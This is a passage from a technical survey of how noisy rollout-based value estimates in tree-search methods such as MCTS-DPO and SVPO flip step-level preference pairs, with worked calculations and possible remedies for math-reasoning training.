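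Another example shows the opposite error. A solution correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23 in base 10, but the reward model trained on the original labels gave this step only 40.3, while the model trained on corrected labels gave it 90.6. These scores are outputs of trained networks rather than success rates from rollouts, so they show what a network can learn from noisy labels but not how often the completer failed on these steps.

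Xie, Xu and colleagues found that value estimates deviated widely from human labels regardless of the number of rollouts. If a rule accepts a step after any successful rollout, adding rollouts can make the bias worse. For example, if the completer repairs a mistake in one rollout out of ten, the rule will accept the mistaken step 57% of the time with eight rollouts and 97% of the time with 32.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

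A rollout can also succeed without correcting a mistake. Two mistakes may cancel out, later steps may not use a false statement, or the model may guess correctly. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If the completer can only guess after a step, at least one of eight rollouts will be right 90% of the time. MCTS-DPO trained on multiple-choice science questions, and even an average over many rollouts would give such a step some credit there.

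Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had people check the reasoning in solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the right answer. A substantial share contained errors, and the share was larger on harder problems. Checking the final answer can't expose these errors, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their correction doesn't either.

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer but have at least one wrong step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested how often reward models found the wrong step in these solutions. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with rollout labels, found it in 3.8% of cases on average across the four parts of the benchmark. The same base model trained on the human labels of PRM800K found it in 38.2%. The two training sets contain different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

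### Rollout labels against human and model judgments

The Qwen team also ran a more controlled comparison, labelling the same 860,000 solutions once with rollouts and once with a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each solution and judged its steps. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and a third on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K.

The first four columns show how well each reward model located the first error, if any, in each ProcessBench solution. They report F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. The last column shows the average accuracy on seven benchmarks when each reward model chose the best of eight answers from another model.

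| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

Rollout labels worked best on grade-school problems and much worse on olympiad problems. The reward model trained on them accepted 91.2% of the error-free solutions from GSM8K but only 41.3% of those from OlympiadBench. The model trained on a judge's labels accepted 97.1% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions. Since both models learned from the same solutions, the difference must come from the labels. This pattern would arise if completers often fail on hard problems even when they start from a correct partial solution.

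The order is reversed in the last column, where the rollout-trained model did best and the human-trained model worst. The differences are only about half a point each, and none of the three models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2. But the reversal makes sense if rollout labels measure the chance of a right answer better than they measure soundness. These labels may therefore be less flawed than the ProcessBench scores suggest for training a policy only to get more answers right.

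The two labelling methods, the judge and the rollouts, placed the first error at the same step in only about 40% of the data. The judge also makes mistakes, so we can't count all of the other 60% as errors in the rollout labels.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Reward models got worse as the requirement rose, and did best when one success was enough. This suggests that a low success rate usually reflects a hard problem and not a faulty step. MCTS-DPO and SVPO compare the rates themselves, so they may rank one sound step above another because the solution is easier to finish from there.

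Luo and colleagues got a different result. Their reward models classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on the success rate, against 63.3% when trained on whether any rollout had succeeded. They had excluded questions that were too easy or too hard for the completer, which may have made the rates more informative. They say the precise effect of label noise on their reward models remains uncertain.

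### Errors added by the search

Even with an ideal completer, some Q-values would still be inaccurate because the search adds errors when it combines results. These errors matter whichever target the Q-value is meant to measure.

SVPO scores unfinished solutions as 0, which pulls Q-values towards 0. This can distort the ranking of sibling steps, because some lead to an answer more quickly than others and so have fewer unfinished solutions. Suppose ten rounds go through each of two steps. The first step produces six right answers, two wrong ones and two unfinished solutions, so its Q-value is 0.4. The second produces three right answers and seven unfinished solutions, so its Q-value is 0.3. The first ranks higher, even though every finished solution after the second was right.

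The same rule raises the values of bad steps. A step with two wrong answers and eight unfinished solutions gets −0.2, while one with three right answers and seven wrong ones gets −0.4. The search therefore ranks the first step higher, even though it has never led to a right answer. MCTS-DPO avoids most of this problem by running its rollouts to the end.

A second error comes from averages weighted by visits, which both methods use in some form. Suppose a prefix leads to two possible next steps, with success rates of 0.8 and 0, and the policy is equally likely to write either. The prefix's true chance of success is then 0.4. If the search visits each step once, the weighted average is also 0.4. If it spends 16 of 20 visits on the better step, the average rises to 0.64.

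The higher figure overstates what the policy will achieve alone, though it is a reasonable forecast for a policy guided by search. It also makes comparisons unfair, because two siblings with the same prospects can get values of 0.64 and 0.4 if the search explored below one of them for longer.

An early failure can make the estimate too low. Suppose a step has a true success rate of 0.5, and the search tries it a second time only if the first try succeeds. Half the time, the first try fails and the recorded average is 0. The other half of the time, the recorded average is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, for a mean of 0.75. The expected estimate is therefore 0.375, even though each rollout was a fair sample. PUCT's exploration bonus reduces this bias if the search runs long enough.

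### Value networks and self-evaluation

A value network can replace rollouts, as in the AlphaLLM search, but it is trained on a limited set of prefixes. A tree may contain steps unlike any of them, especially after training has changed the policy's outputs. A second rollout from such a prefix may correct the first, but a fixed network always returns the same value for the same text. The search also visits high-scoring prefixes more often, so it tends to favor those whose values are too high. Searching further from such a prefix can correct the error only if the network's values for the longer prefixes are more accurate.

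The Qwen team's results are indirect evidence that learned scorers can do badly on harder material, because the experiment tested judgments of whether steps were correct, not forecasts of success. Unfamiliar problems can't be the only cause, since the model trained on human labels for only MATH problems still did best on both olympiad sets.

Self-evaluation in MCTS-DPO is another source of error because it depends heavily on the reference answer in the prompt. Xie and colleagues' full test results, in percent, also cover science questions and how accurate the scores are as right-or-wrong verdicts. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing.

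| Test | AUC with reference | AUC without | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 42.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 65.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 48.4 |

The policy probably fails on MATH without the reference because a model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem often lacks the knowledge to check a solution too. Even with the reference, a wrong solution scored higher than a right one in almost a quarter of comparisons. Accuracy was 48.8% although the AUC was 76.6%, which suggests that the scores ranked solutions fairly well but the cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" was in the wrong place.

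The policy's confidence adds between 0 and 1 to the score of a finished solution, while a right answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one, so confidence can never lift a single wrong solution above a right one. It can still lift a worse step above a better one when scores are averaged over several endings. If one step leads to three right answers in five and its sibling to two in five, their average outcomes are 0.2 and −0.2. Without discounting, the sibling then scores higher if the policy's average confidence is more than 0.4 higher for the sibling's endings than for the first step's.

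## How do value errors pass into the pairs and the trained policy?

An error in a Q-value harms the policy only if it changes which step in the pair is preferred. Suppose two sibling steps have true success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, and the tree estimates them at 0.9 and 0.3. Both estimates are off by 0.2, but the better step is still preferred. If the estimates are instead 0.55 and 0.6, the errors are smaller, but the preference is reversed and training pushes the policy towards the worse step.

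### How often chance reverses a pair

Take two siblings with $k$ independent rollouts each. Let $X$ be the number of successes after the better step and $Y$ the number after the worse one. Both follow a binomial distribution, so the chance of ranking the steps correctly is

$$P(X>Y)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(X=i)\,P(Y<i).$$

The table applies this formula to invented success rates. Its figures, in percent, are worked calculations and not experimental results.

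| True success rates | Rollouts per step | Correct | Reversed | Tied | Reversed, as a share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 40 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 8 | 56.3 | 25.5 | 18.2 | 31 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 32 | 75.3 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 19 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 1 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 20 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 8 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 6 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 32 | 99.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

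With a gap of 0.1 and eight rollouts per step, almost a third of the untied pairs are reversed. With 32 rollouts, about a fifth are still reversed. Widening the gap to 0.3 lowers the share much more, to 6% with only eight rollouts.

The single-rollout rows are relevant to MCTS-DPO, where each first step receives about one visit on average. Half of these comparisons would tie on the final answer. The tied steps would still become preference pairs, but their labels would depend on the policy's confidence in its own working.

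Reversing a close pair does less harm than reversing a wide one. If the policy takes the 0.5 step instead of the 0.6 step, its success rate from that point falls by 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the wider pair. But with eight rollouts, close pairs are reversed so much more often that their average loss is larger, at about 0.026 (0.1 × 25.5%) compared with about 0.017 (0.3 × 5.6%).

A weak completer can cause more reversals even if it affects both steps equally. If it halves their success rates, from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.25, the true order stays the same but the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05. With eight rollouts per step, the share of untied pairs ranked in the wrong order then rises from 31% to 39%.

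SVPO's rule makes mistakes in other cases, because it contrasts a step that has led to a right answer with one that has not. In a simplified version with eight rollouts per step, a pair is reversed if the better step fails every time and the worse one succeeds at least once. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, fewer than 0.1% of comparisons produce a reversed pair, and the steps rarely form a pair at all because both nearly always succeed at least once. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the better step fails all eight times in 17% of cases, and 21% of the resulting pairs are reversed. The mistakes therefore fall mainly on steps from which the policy rarely succeeds.

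The preferred side has a similar problem. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes labels that count a step as correct if any rollout succeeds, and shows that positive labels are least reliable when only a few rollouts succeeded. SVPO is partly protected because it prefers the correct step with the highest Q-value.

### Choosing the extremes

A group of siblings offers more chances for error than a single pair. Suppose four siblings all have a true success rate of 0.5, so there is nothing to learn from comparing them. With eight rollouts each, the estimates have a standard error of 0.177. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is 2.06 standard deviations, so the best and worst estimates differ by about

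$$2.06 \times 0.177 \approx 0.36 .$$

On average, then, the tree's estimate is about 0.68 for one of these equal steps and about 0.32 for another. A rule that pairs the highest Q-value with the lowest makes these two steps a training pair like any other. The gap between them would be 0.73 on a reward scale from −1 to 1. With 32 rollouts per step, the gap on the original scale falls to 0.18. These figures are also calculations, based on a normal approximation.

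A margin rule reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If two equally good siblings have eight rollouts each, their observed success rates differ by more than 0.25 about 21% of the time. Four equally good siblings form six pairs, so a margin of 0.25 would still admit an average of 1.3 false pairs per group. With 32 rollouts each, the chance for each pair drops to about 3%.

Reinforcement learning has long faced the same effect because many algorithms update their values using the highest Q-value among the available actions. In simulations of a small decision problem, *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) found that the overestimate grew with the noise. Overestimation was less likely when the actions' true values differed widely, because the best action then reliably had the highest estimate. Many prefixes in reasoning trees lack this protection,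 since most steps in a solution are not critical and sibling steps have similar values.

Uneven visit counts make the highest and lowest value estimates even less reliable. If a step's true success rate is 0.5, the chance that its observed rate is 0 or 1 is one in two after two rollouts, but about two in a million after 20. The highest and lowest ranks therefore tend to go to steps with few rollouts.

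The search corrects overestimated step values more than underestimated ones. If a poor step succeeds twice by luck, its high Q-value leads the search to visit it more, and its average falls. If a good step fails twice, the search rarely visits it again, so its value stays low. We should therefore expect more good steps wrongly placed on the dispreferred side than bad steps wrongly placed on the preferred side.

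The risk of wrongly low values is high in MCTS-DPO because its five rounds of search per step leave little time to retry a step that failed. The method also favors parent nodes whose children have uneven visit counts, where a low value is most likely to rest on one or two failures.

### What DPO learns from a comparison that is sometimes wrong

If the same comparison comes up many times and its label is wrong in a fraction $e$ of cases, DPO can average out the errors. For the better step over the worse one, let $h$ be the scaled difference in log-ratios from the step-level DPO loss. The expected loss is

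$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(h)-e\log\sigma(-h).$$

Its derivative is zero when $\sigma(h)=1-e$, so the best value is

$$h^*=\log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive the general form of this result, in which even the clean preference can be uncertain.

The best value, $h^*$, is 2.2 with 10% of labels wrong and 0.85 with 30% wrong. With half wrong it is 0, so the policy has nothing to learn. As long as fewer than half are wrong, $h^*$ is positive and the policy still moves towards the better step.

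Even a small $h^*$ can mean a large change in probabilities when $\beta$ is small. The siblings with rates of 0.6 and 0.5 give 56.3 correct labels for every 25.5 reversed ones, so $h^*$ is about 0.79. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy reaches this optimum when its ratio of the better step's probability to the worse step's is about 2,800 times the reference's ratio. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor is only 4.9.

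Noisy labels can convey the size of a gap, as the randomly drawn labels do in Setlur and colleagues' theorem. With eight rollouts, $h^*$ is 0.79 for a gap of 0.1 and 2.72 for a gap of 0.3. But the policy would have to be trained on many independently labelled copies of the same comparison, which search trees rarely provide.

### When each comparison appears once

SVPO may build several trees for one question, so the question can recur as a prefix. Deeper prefixes rarely recur, because the policy words its steps differently each time. A typical pair therefore has only one label, which the optimizer sees again in every epoch. For that pair alone, the loss approaches its lowest value as $h$ goes to positive or negative infinity, depending on the label.

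The policy can still average over errors if many different pairs cover the same skill. For example, one pair may compare "3 × 4 = 12" with "3 × 4 = 14", while others compare correct and incorrect products of different numbers. If most of the labels are right, the policy learns to prefer correct multiplication, which counteracts the effect of the reversed pairs.

DPO gives the reversed pairs more weight as this learning proceeds. Suppose the policy has learned a general preference that gives the better step an $h$ of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a gradient factor of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. A reversed pair has a factor of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, because its better step is labelled as dispreferred. Each reversed pair therefore has about seven times the weight of a correct one. If 12% of the pairs are reversed, the opposing updates to this preference balance, which is the same optimum as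 for a recurring comparison.

From then on, strengthening the general preference would raise the average loss. The policy can reduce the loss further only by memorizing the wrong labels, which means learning details that distinguish the reversed pairs from the correctly labelled ones, such as the names or numbers in a particular question.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied when averaging succeeds. They analyze training that stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. In their model, each example belongs to one of two clusters, which favor opposite responses, and each label is flipped with probability $\epsilon$. They bound the share of new pairs that the trained policy ranks wrongly. With $N$ training pairs, the bound holds if

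$$\epsilon \le \frac12 - \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The bound itself doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, so in this range a higher flip rate need not cause more mistakes on new pairs. The square root shrinks almost eightfold as $N$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, so large datasets can tolerate flip rates close to one half.

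Pairs from reasoning trees probably fit this model less well. Arithmetic slips, wrong substitutions and misread questions don't all differ from good steps in the same direction, so each kind of mistake may have far fewer than $N$ pairs to average over. Many runs also train for several epochs, which gives the policy more chances to memorize labels.

### SVPO's test on new trees

In a ranking test by Chen and colleagues, the SVPO policy did far better on training pairs than on pairs from new trees, which is the clearest sign of memorization in step-level training.

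Noise in the labels may account for part of the gap. The search also produced the test labels, so some are presumably wrong. If 31% of them were reversed, as in the calculation for the close pair, a perfect judge of steps would agree with only 69% of the labels. The same limit would apply to the training pairs, and a policy could exceed it only by fitting the errors. SVPO's label error rate is unknown, so it is unclear how much of its poor result on new trees comes from bad labels and how much from a bad ranking.

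Chen and colleagues also trained the value head only on which step in each pair was preferred, without fitting it to the Q-values. This version learned the training pairs easily, as the policy did, but its results on new trees were relatively stable. The value head and the policy share nearly all their weights, so the pairs alone don't explain why the policy generalized so badly. A policy expresses its preference through the probabilities of particular tokens, which may make it easier to memorize labels along with the exact wording of steps.

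The SVPO policy ranked pairs poorly but still solved more test problems than its supervised starting point, so poor ranking doesn't necessarily mean poor answers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) even found that, as label noise increased, one version of its method became slightly better at classifying test pairs while its win rate for generated text fell. The paper suggests that the noise kept the model from overfitting to weak preferences. SVPO's ranking test is therefore weak evidence of how much the reversed pairs reduced answer accuracy, though it is good evidence of memorization.

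### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels directly by reversing a known share of labels they trust. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, for summaries of Reddit posts and helpful replies in dialogue. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter policy and had it write eight responses to each prompt. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, then corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50% before running DPO.

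Performance is measured by win rate, the share of test prompts on which the judge preferred the DPO policy's response to the starting policy's. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the policy when 45% of the labels were wrong, and made the policy worse only when the labels were completely random.

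Gao and colleagues tested three sources of label error. One flipped every label with the same probability, another made mistakes more likely when the two rewards were close, and the third added Gaussian noise to the rewards before comparing them. The three did similar harm at equal noise rates. The second and third are more like the errors in a search tree, where rollout noise mostly reverses pairs whose values are close.

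Later experiments with newer models found that plain DPO loses quality as noise rises, though by differing amounts. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, which hurt every method, and plain DPO was highly sensitive. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested Phi-3-mini, a model of about three billion parameters, and found that plain DPO fell behind a more robust variant at high noise levels. When an AI judge rated the responses, however, the variant generally did worse than other methods at low noise levels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tested flip rates from 5% to 30% on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a method that estimates which labels are wrong had the best results at every rate.

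A larger set of comparisons can compensate for some of the noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which had labels that differed from the noiseless ones. The experiment fixed the labels before training, as a finished search tree does. The scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

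All of these experiments flipped preferences between whole responses. No published study appears to have reversed a controlled share of sibling-step pairs from a search tree and then trained on them. The closest work is *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025), which studies a form of DPO where annotators score separate segments of each response. It describes several ways noise could enter, including a swap of the preferred and rejected responses, and develops a loss that allows for such swaps. Its segments belong to two complete responses, so they are not alternative continuations of one prefix.

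The whole-response results are at best a rough guide to step-level training. If they carried over, training on a tree with 20% of its pairs reversed would lose some of its benefit, and training on one with close to 40% reversed could lose most of it. But a wrong step label affects one line rather than the hundreds of tokens in a whole response. The error is also more specific, and fewer other pairs contradict it.

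### Errors that point the same way

Randomly reversed preference pairs partly cancel because they push the policy in different directions. But biased values can favor the same kind of step across thousands of trees, and the policy then learns the bias as a general rule.

Suppose a sound but difficult step leads the completer to the right answer half the time. A sibling contains a mistake, but the completer notices and repairs it often enough to succeed 60% of the time. If the aim is to reward sound reasoning, the pair should prefer the first step. The earlier table shows what happens with the roles reversed:

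| Rollouts per step | Label favors the flawed step | Label favors the sound step | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56.3% | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| 32 | 75.3% | 17.5% | 7.2% |

More rollouts now make the labels worse. With 32 rollouts, 81% of the untied pairs favor the flawed step. The best log-odds margin for the sound step is $\log(17.5/75.3)$, or −1.46, so DPO trains the policy to prefer the flawed step, and more pairs of the same kind only make the policy more confident in that preference.

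Qu and colleagues' analysis covers this case by letting the flip rate vary from pair to pair and depend on which response is truly better. A dataset can have a modest average flip rate and still contain a group of pairs in which most labels are wrong. If those pairs share a recognizable feature, such as a shortcut that later steps can repair, the policy is likely to learn the wrong preference and apply it to other responses with that feature.

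The policy then learns to write steps that the evaluator scores highly. Rollouts reward flawed steps if the completer can still reach the correct answer, SVPO's search favors steps that reach an answer within its limits, and self-evaluation rewards steps that look correct to the model. This hurts performance on harder questions, where the policy makes the same mistake and no longer corrects it. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) points out that in long reasoning, a wrong step may even help the model discover its own error, which makes it unclear whether the step should be preferred or dispreferred.

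Systematic errors can be less damaging than random ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated agents from preferences between pairs of behaviors. In a walking task, the average return fell from 848 when 10% of the preferences were flipped uniformly at random to 120 when 40% were. In another experiment, a small vision-language model supplied the preferences, and 45.8% of them were wrong. The agent still learned, whereas training failed completely with uniform noise at the same rate. This may be because the model mostly made mistakes when comparing behaviors of similar quality, where a wrong preference does little harm.

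Gao and colleagues compared three types of noise, but none consistently favored a particular kind of response, so their results don't establish how much harm wrong labels from search trees cause. That harm depends not only on the overall share of wrong labels but also on how much worse the wrongly preferred steps are and whether they have something in common.

### What happened when MCTS-DPO had better labels

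Xie and colleagues give the most direct evidence from a tree-based method. The reference solutions raised the accuracy of their training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%, a ninefold cut in the share of wrong signals, and the policy's accuracy on MATH rose from 32.2% to 34.7%. On a test set of 5,000 questions, this is about 125 more right answers, probably too many to be chance. The gain is also about what one would expect from the label-flipping experiments, where removing errors brought modest gains when fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong.

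But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label noise, because the reference solutions changed the steps as well as the labels. Some of the gain could come from learning correct steps that the policy would not have sampled itself. The reference solutions could also have provided pairs for hard questions that had none before because the search had found no right answer.

Xie and colleagues also attribute the similar results of step pairs and whole-solution pairs on MATH to label accuracy. A program can check a complete solution's final answer, whereas the label on a step depends on an estimate. Step pairs therefore give the policy more specific feedback, but their labels are wrong more often.

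Setlur and colleagues point out that training on a pair of complete solutions raises the likelihood of every step in the correct one, including any mistakes, and lowers the likelihood of every step in the incorrect one, including the sound steps. A correctly labeled pair therefore trains many of its steps in the wrong direction. Step pairs avoid this problem only to the extent that the tree's values are accurate.

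A cleaner experiment would build one set of trees with reference solutions and train two policies on the resulting pairs, one with the original labels and one with labels reversed at random until only 81.2% were correct. Because both policies would train on the same steps, any difference in accuracy would come from the labels. A third run could reverse the same number of labels, but only where a completer had repaired a flawed step, to test whether biased errors do more harm than random ones.

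## What limits the harm from wrong value estimates?

A designer can limit the harm from wrong labels by changing how values are estimated, how pairs are chosen, the loss, or the order of training, or by training a separate scorer instead of the policy. Most known remedies reduce random errors. Few correct a bias that every rollout shares, and some make it worse.

### More rollouts where siblings are close

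Suppose two siblings have true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each gets $k$ rollouts. By a normal approximation, the chance of reversing the pair falls to about 5% when

$$k \approx 1.645^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Determining which of two sibling steps is better takes about 12 rollouts per step if their success rates are 0.8 and 0.5, but about 130 if the rates are 0.6 and 0.5. Extra rollouts should therefore go to siblings whose order is still uncertain. However, the closer pair needs about ten times as many rollouts, and ranking it backwards does only a third as much harm. If a pair's order is still uncertain after a modest number of rollouts, dropping the pair takes less compute than continuing to sample.

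When distributing rollouts, PUCT favors steps that look good over steps whose rank is uncertain. Extra search is also slow. With five rounds per step, MCTS-DPO took about two minutes per question on one A100 GPU, or roughly 30 days for a full pass over 24,000 questions.

OmegaPRM finds the first error in a wrong solution with fewer rollouts than checking every step would need. Luo and colleagues first test the prefix that ends halfway through the solution. If any rollout from there succeeds, they look for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They keep halving the remaining part, so a solution cut into 16 pieces takes about four checks instead of 16. With the same computation, their full method produced 15 million labels, while checking every step produced 200,000.

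The compute saved could be used to run four times as many rollouts per check. That would help because one wrong result at the midpoint sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. For a sound prefix with a 20% success rate, using 32 rollouts instead of eight lowers the chance that all of them fail from 17% to less than 0.1%. But extra rollouts also give the completer more chances to reach the correct answer from a flawed prefix.

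### Removing questions that are too easy or too hard

To reduce errors from failed completions and hidden repairs, Luo and colleagues had the model answer each of 12,000 MATH training questions 32 times and removed every question it always or never got right. This required generating 384,000 solutions before the search began.

The filter removes only the hardest and easiest questions. A question with a 5% success rate has an 81% chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts, so it usually stays. On such a question, all eight rollouts from a sound first step can easily fail. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some of this noise will remain, and they did not train a reward model without the filter for comparison.

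A stricter filter would give cleaner labels, since Ding and colleagues found rollout labels most reliable on questions with a success rate of at least 0.75. But it would also remove the questions the policy could learn the most from.

For preference pairs, the upper limit on how often the policy solves a question may be more useful than the lower limit. SVPO already gets no pairs from a question the policy never solves. On a question it always solves, all sibling steps tie on the final answer, so MCTS-DPO would rank them by the policy's confidence alone. Removing such questions also removes those the policy has memorized, where Setlur and colleagues found that success rates no longer identify the important steps.

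### A minimum gap in value

AlphaLLM-CPL's margin rule needs no extra search, but it reduces the number of pairs. For siblings with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and eight rollouts each, a margin of 0.25 lowers the share of kept pairs that are reversed from 31% to 20%, but keeps only 24% of the comparisons. With 32 rollouts each and no margin, 19% of kept pairs are reversed and 93% of the comparisons are kept. The two approaches yield almost the same number of pairs per rollout.

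When some pairs of steps in a tree have similar success rates and others have rates that are far apart, the margin also shifts the training set towards the second kind, where the choice of step matters more. For two steps with success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, it keeps 49% of comparisons, and fewer than 1% of those rank the worse step higher.

A fixed margin can still select pairs whose values differ only by chance, because a small sample can produce a large gap. If two siblings both have a true success rate of 0.5, the chance that their estimates differ by more than 0.25 is 21% with eight rollouts each and 62.5% with two. The margin therefore lets through many pairs that the search has barely explored. Wang and colleagues chose their margin of 1 empirically and report no results for other values, so their experiments don't show how much it helped.

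### Testing the gap against the noise

A better threshold would take the visit counts into account. With rewards of 1 and −1, one result has a variance of about $1-Q^2$, so the gap in units of its standard error is

$$z=\frac{Q_w-Q_l}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1-Q_w^2}{N_w}+\dfrac{1-Q_l^2}{N_l}}}.$$

$N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visit counts of the preferred and dispreferred steps. In the running example, B has a Q-value of 0.70 from five visits, and C has −0.10 from three. Despite the large gap of 0.80, $z$ is only 1.2. The pair A and C also has a $z$ of 1.2, so a threshold of 2 would reject both pairs.

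The formula fails when a step has only right or only wrong answers, because the estimated variance is then zero. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each step avoids this. Comparing a step that has two successes with one that has two failures then gives a $z$ of 1.6 instead of infinity.

The threshold must also be higher when the rule compares only the siblings with the highest and lowest value estimates. For two equally good siblings chosen in advance, $z$ exceeds 2 in either direction about 5% of the time. For the highest and lowest estimates among four equally good siblings, this happens about 19% of the time, and the threshold would have to rise to about 2.6 to restore the 5% rate. Strict thresholds also reject many real differences. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, only about a quarter of pairs pass a threshold of 2 after eight rollouts each, and about three quarters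 pass after 32.

Fresh rollouts address selection more directly. After the search picks the best and worst siblings, the pair is kept only if new, independent rollouts also show a gap between them. Suppose four siblings all have a true success rate of 0.5 and each gets eight rollouts. The highest and lowest estimates differ by more than 0.25 in 59% of such groups. If eight fresh rollouts per step must also show a gap of more than 0.25 in the same direction, only about 6% of all groups yield a false pair.

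The fresh test adds at most 16 rollouts to the original 32. It would also reject about half of the pairs with a real gap of 0.3. Requiring only the same order, with no minimum gap, would keep 85% of those pairs but let through more false ones. These figures are calculations, and MCTS-DPO, SVPO and AlphaLLM-CPL don't include such a check.

The standard error doesn't measure the mistakes of a value network, so for AlphaLLM-CPL both tests would need rollouts to a final answer.

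### What label smoothing does in MCTS-DPO

The DPO loss described so far leaves out one part of MCTS-DPO. Because the Q-based labels are noisy, Xie and colleagues use visit counts to soften each label. Let $h$ be the scaled difference in log-ratios from the step-level DPO loss. The loss for one pair is

$$\ell=-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(h)-\alpha\log\sigma(-h),\qquad \alpha=\frac{N_l}{N_w+N_l}.$$

The paper doesn't discuss where this loss has its minimum, but its equations determine it. The derivative of the loss is $\sigma(h)-(1-\alpha)$, which is zero when $\sigma(h)=N_w/(N_w+N_l)$. The best value for a single pair is therefore

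$$h^*=\log\frac{N_w}{N_l}.$$

If the preferred step has 12 visits and its sibling has 4, $h^*$ is +1.10. To reach that value with $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy would have to multiply the odds of the preferred step by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. If the visit counts are swapped, $h^*$ is −1.10, and the loss trains the policy towards the step with the lower Q-value.

The Q-based label has no effect on this loss. Swapping "preferred" and "dispreferred" changes the sign of $h$ and turns $\alpha$ into $1-\alpha$, so the loss stays the same. If the code follows the published formulas, the Q-values determine which two siblings form a pair, and the visit counts determine which one the policy learns to favor. This makes MCTS-DPO closer to AlphaZero than its description suggests. With $\beta$ at 1 and a reference that gives both steps the same probability, the policy's odds would match the ratio of visits.

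In the running example, $h^*$ is 0.51, so the loss still favors B over C. But if the rule paired B with A because B has the higher Q-value, $h^*$ would be −0.88, and training would favor A.

Visit counts are reliable only after a long search, and MCTS-DPO runs five rounds per step. Suppose the preferred step has a Q-value of 0.5 from 4 visits and its sibling has 0.1 from 12. The gap is only 0.8 standard errors, so the evidence favors the preferred step only weakly. A correction for uncertainty should therefore move $h^*$ towards zero without changing its sign.

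Visit ratios also don't reflect the amount of evidence, because 2 visits against 1 give the same $\alpha$ as 20 against 10. If both steps have one visit, $\alpha$ is ½ and the pair has no effect at the start of training. The rule for choosing a parent makes such ties less common.

Luo and colleagues train a reward model on pairs of steps, using soft labels that depend on the gap between the steps' estimated success rates. If the rates are $p$ and $q$, the label gives the first step a probability of $\tfrac12(1+p-q)$ of being preferred. Rates of 0.6 and 0.5 give 55%, and rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give 90%. The label always favors the step with the higher estimate, though it too ignores the number of rollouts.

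The visit-count smoothing in MCTS-DPO needs no extra computation, but Xie and colleagues didn't test the method without it. They tested replacing the loss with IPO (identity preference optimization), which uses a squared error and is meant to reduce overfitting. IPO scored higher than the original loss on three of seven science and commonsense tests and lower on four. On ARC-Challenge, IPO scored 75.1% and the original loss 76.4%. On SciQ, IPO scored 89.8% and the original loss 88.5%. Because this comparison changes the whole loss, it provides little evidence about the effect of the smoothing.

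### Robust DPO and a known flip rate

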